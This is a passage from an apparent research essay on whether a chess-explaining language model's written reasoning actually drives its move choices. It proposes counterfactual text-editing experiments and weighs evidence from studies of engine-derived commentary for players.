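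A researcher could tell them apart by editing the text, as Lanham and colleagues did. This would mean keeping the board and Leela's values fixed, rewriting the analysis to favour a different move, and letting Queen give its final answer. The 1,000 positions would suit this test well, because Queen could switch to another move that is almost as good. If it rarely switched, the written reasons probably had little influence.

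The reverse experiment is also possible because Queen receives its information about the board separately from the text. A researcher could keep the text and replace Leela's values with those from a slightly different position. If Queen's move then matched the new values rather than the text, that would be strong evidence that Queen doesn't use the explanation to choose its move. Neither paper reports either experiment.

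### The case for explanations written afterwards

How the model arrived at its move may not matter to a chess student. A coach who sees the right move immediately and then works out how to explain it is still teaching something true. In the example position, the model's statement that Black's pawns trap the king is true regardless of how the model produced it.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) offers some evidence for this view. Stockfish chose the moves and a language model described them, so the text had no part in the choice. The researchers measured each description by how much it helped a player. The player played out each puzzle with or without the description against several strong replies, and the test continued with the reply the player handled worst. Stockfish then scored the final position. The descriptions improved play across 100 Lichess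 puzzles, with o3 and gpt-oss-120b as the players.

In the same experiments, giving the players the engine's moves and replies as raw data usually helped more than prose did, because the prose left out details. Lists of concepts alone, such as "fork", usually helped very little. This is mildly encouraging for Queen, whose lines are better than its concepts. However, following good directions through one puzzle may not teach a player anything that helps with the next.

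Cui and colleagues also ran tests with people and warn against relying on language models as substitutes for them. Harini and colleagues found that people preferred LLAMIA's commentary to the text-only version's for strategic insight and depth. People may prefer commentary that isn't useful, such as a confident account of a plan that doesn't work.

The argument from usefulness also depends on the explanations being true, but about a third of Queen's lines contain a mistake, and a beginner can't tell which ones. A better test of a teaching tool would have one group of students study its explanations and another see only the moves, then compare how well they play new positions without help.
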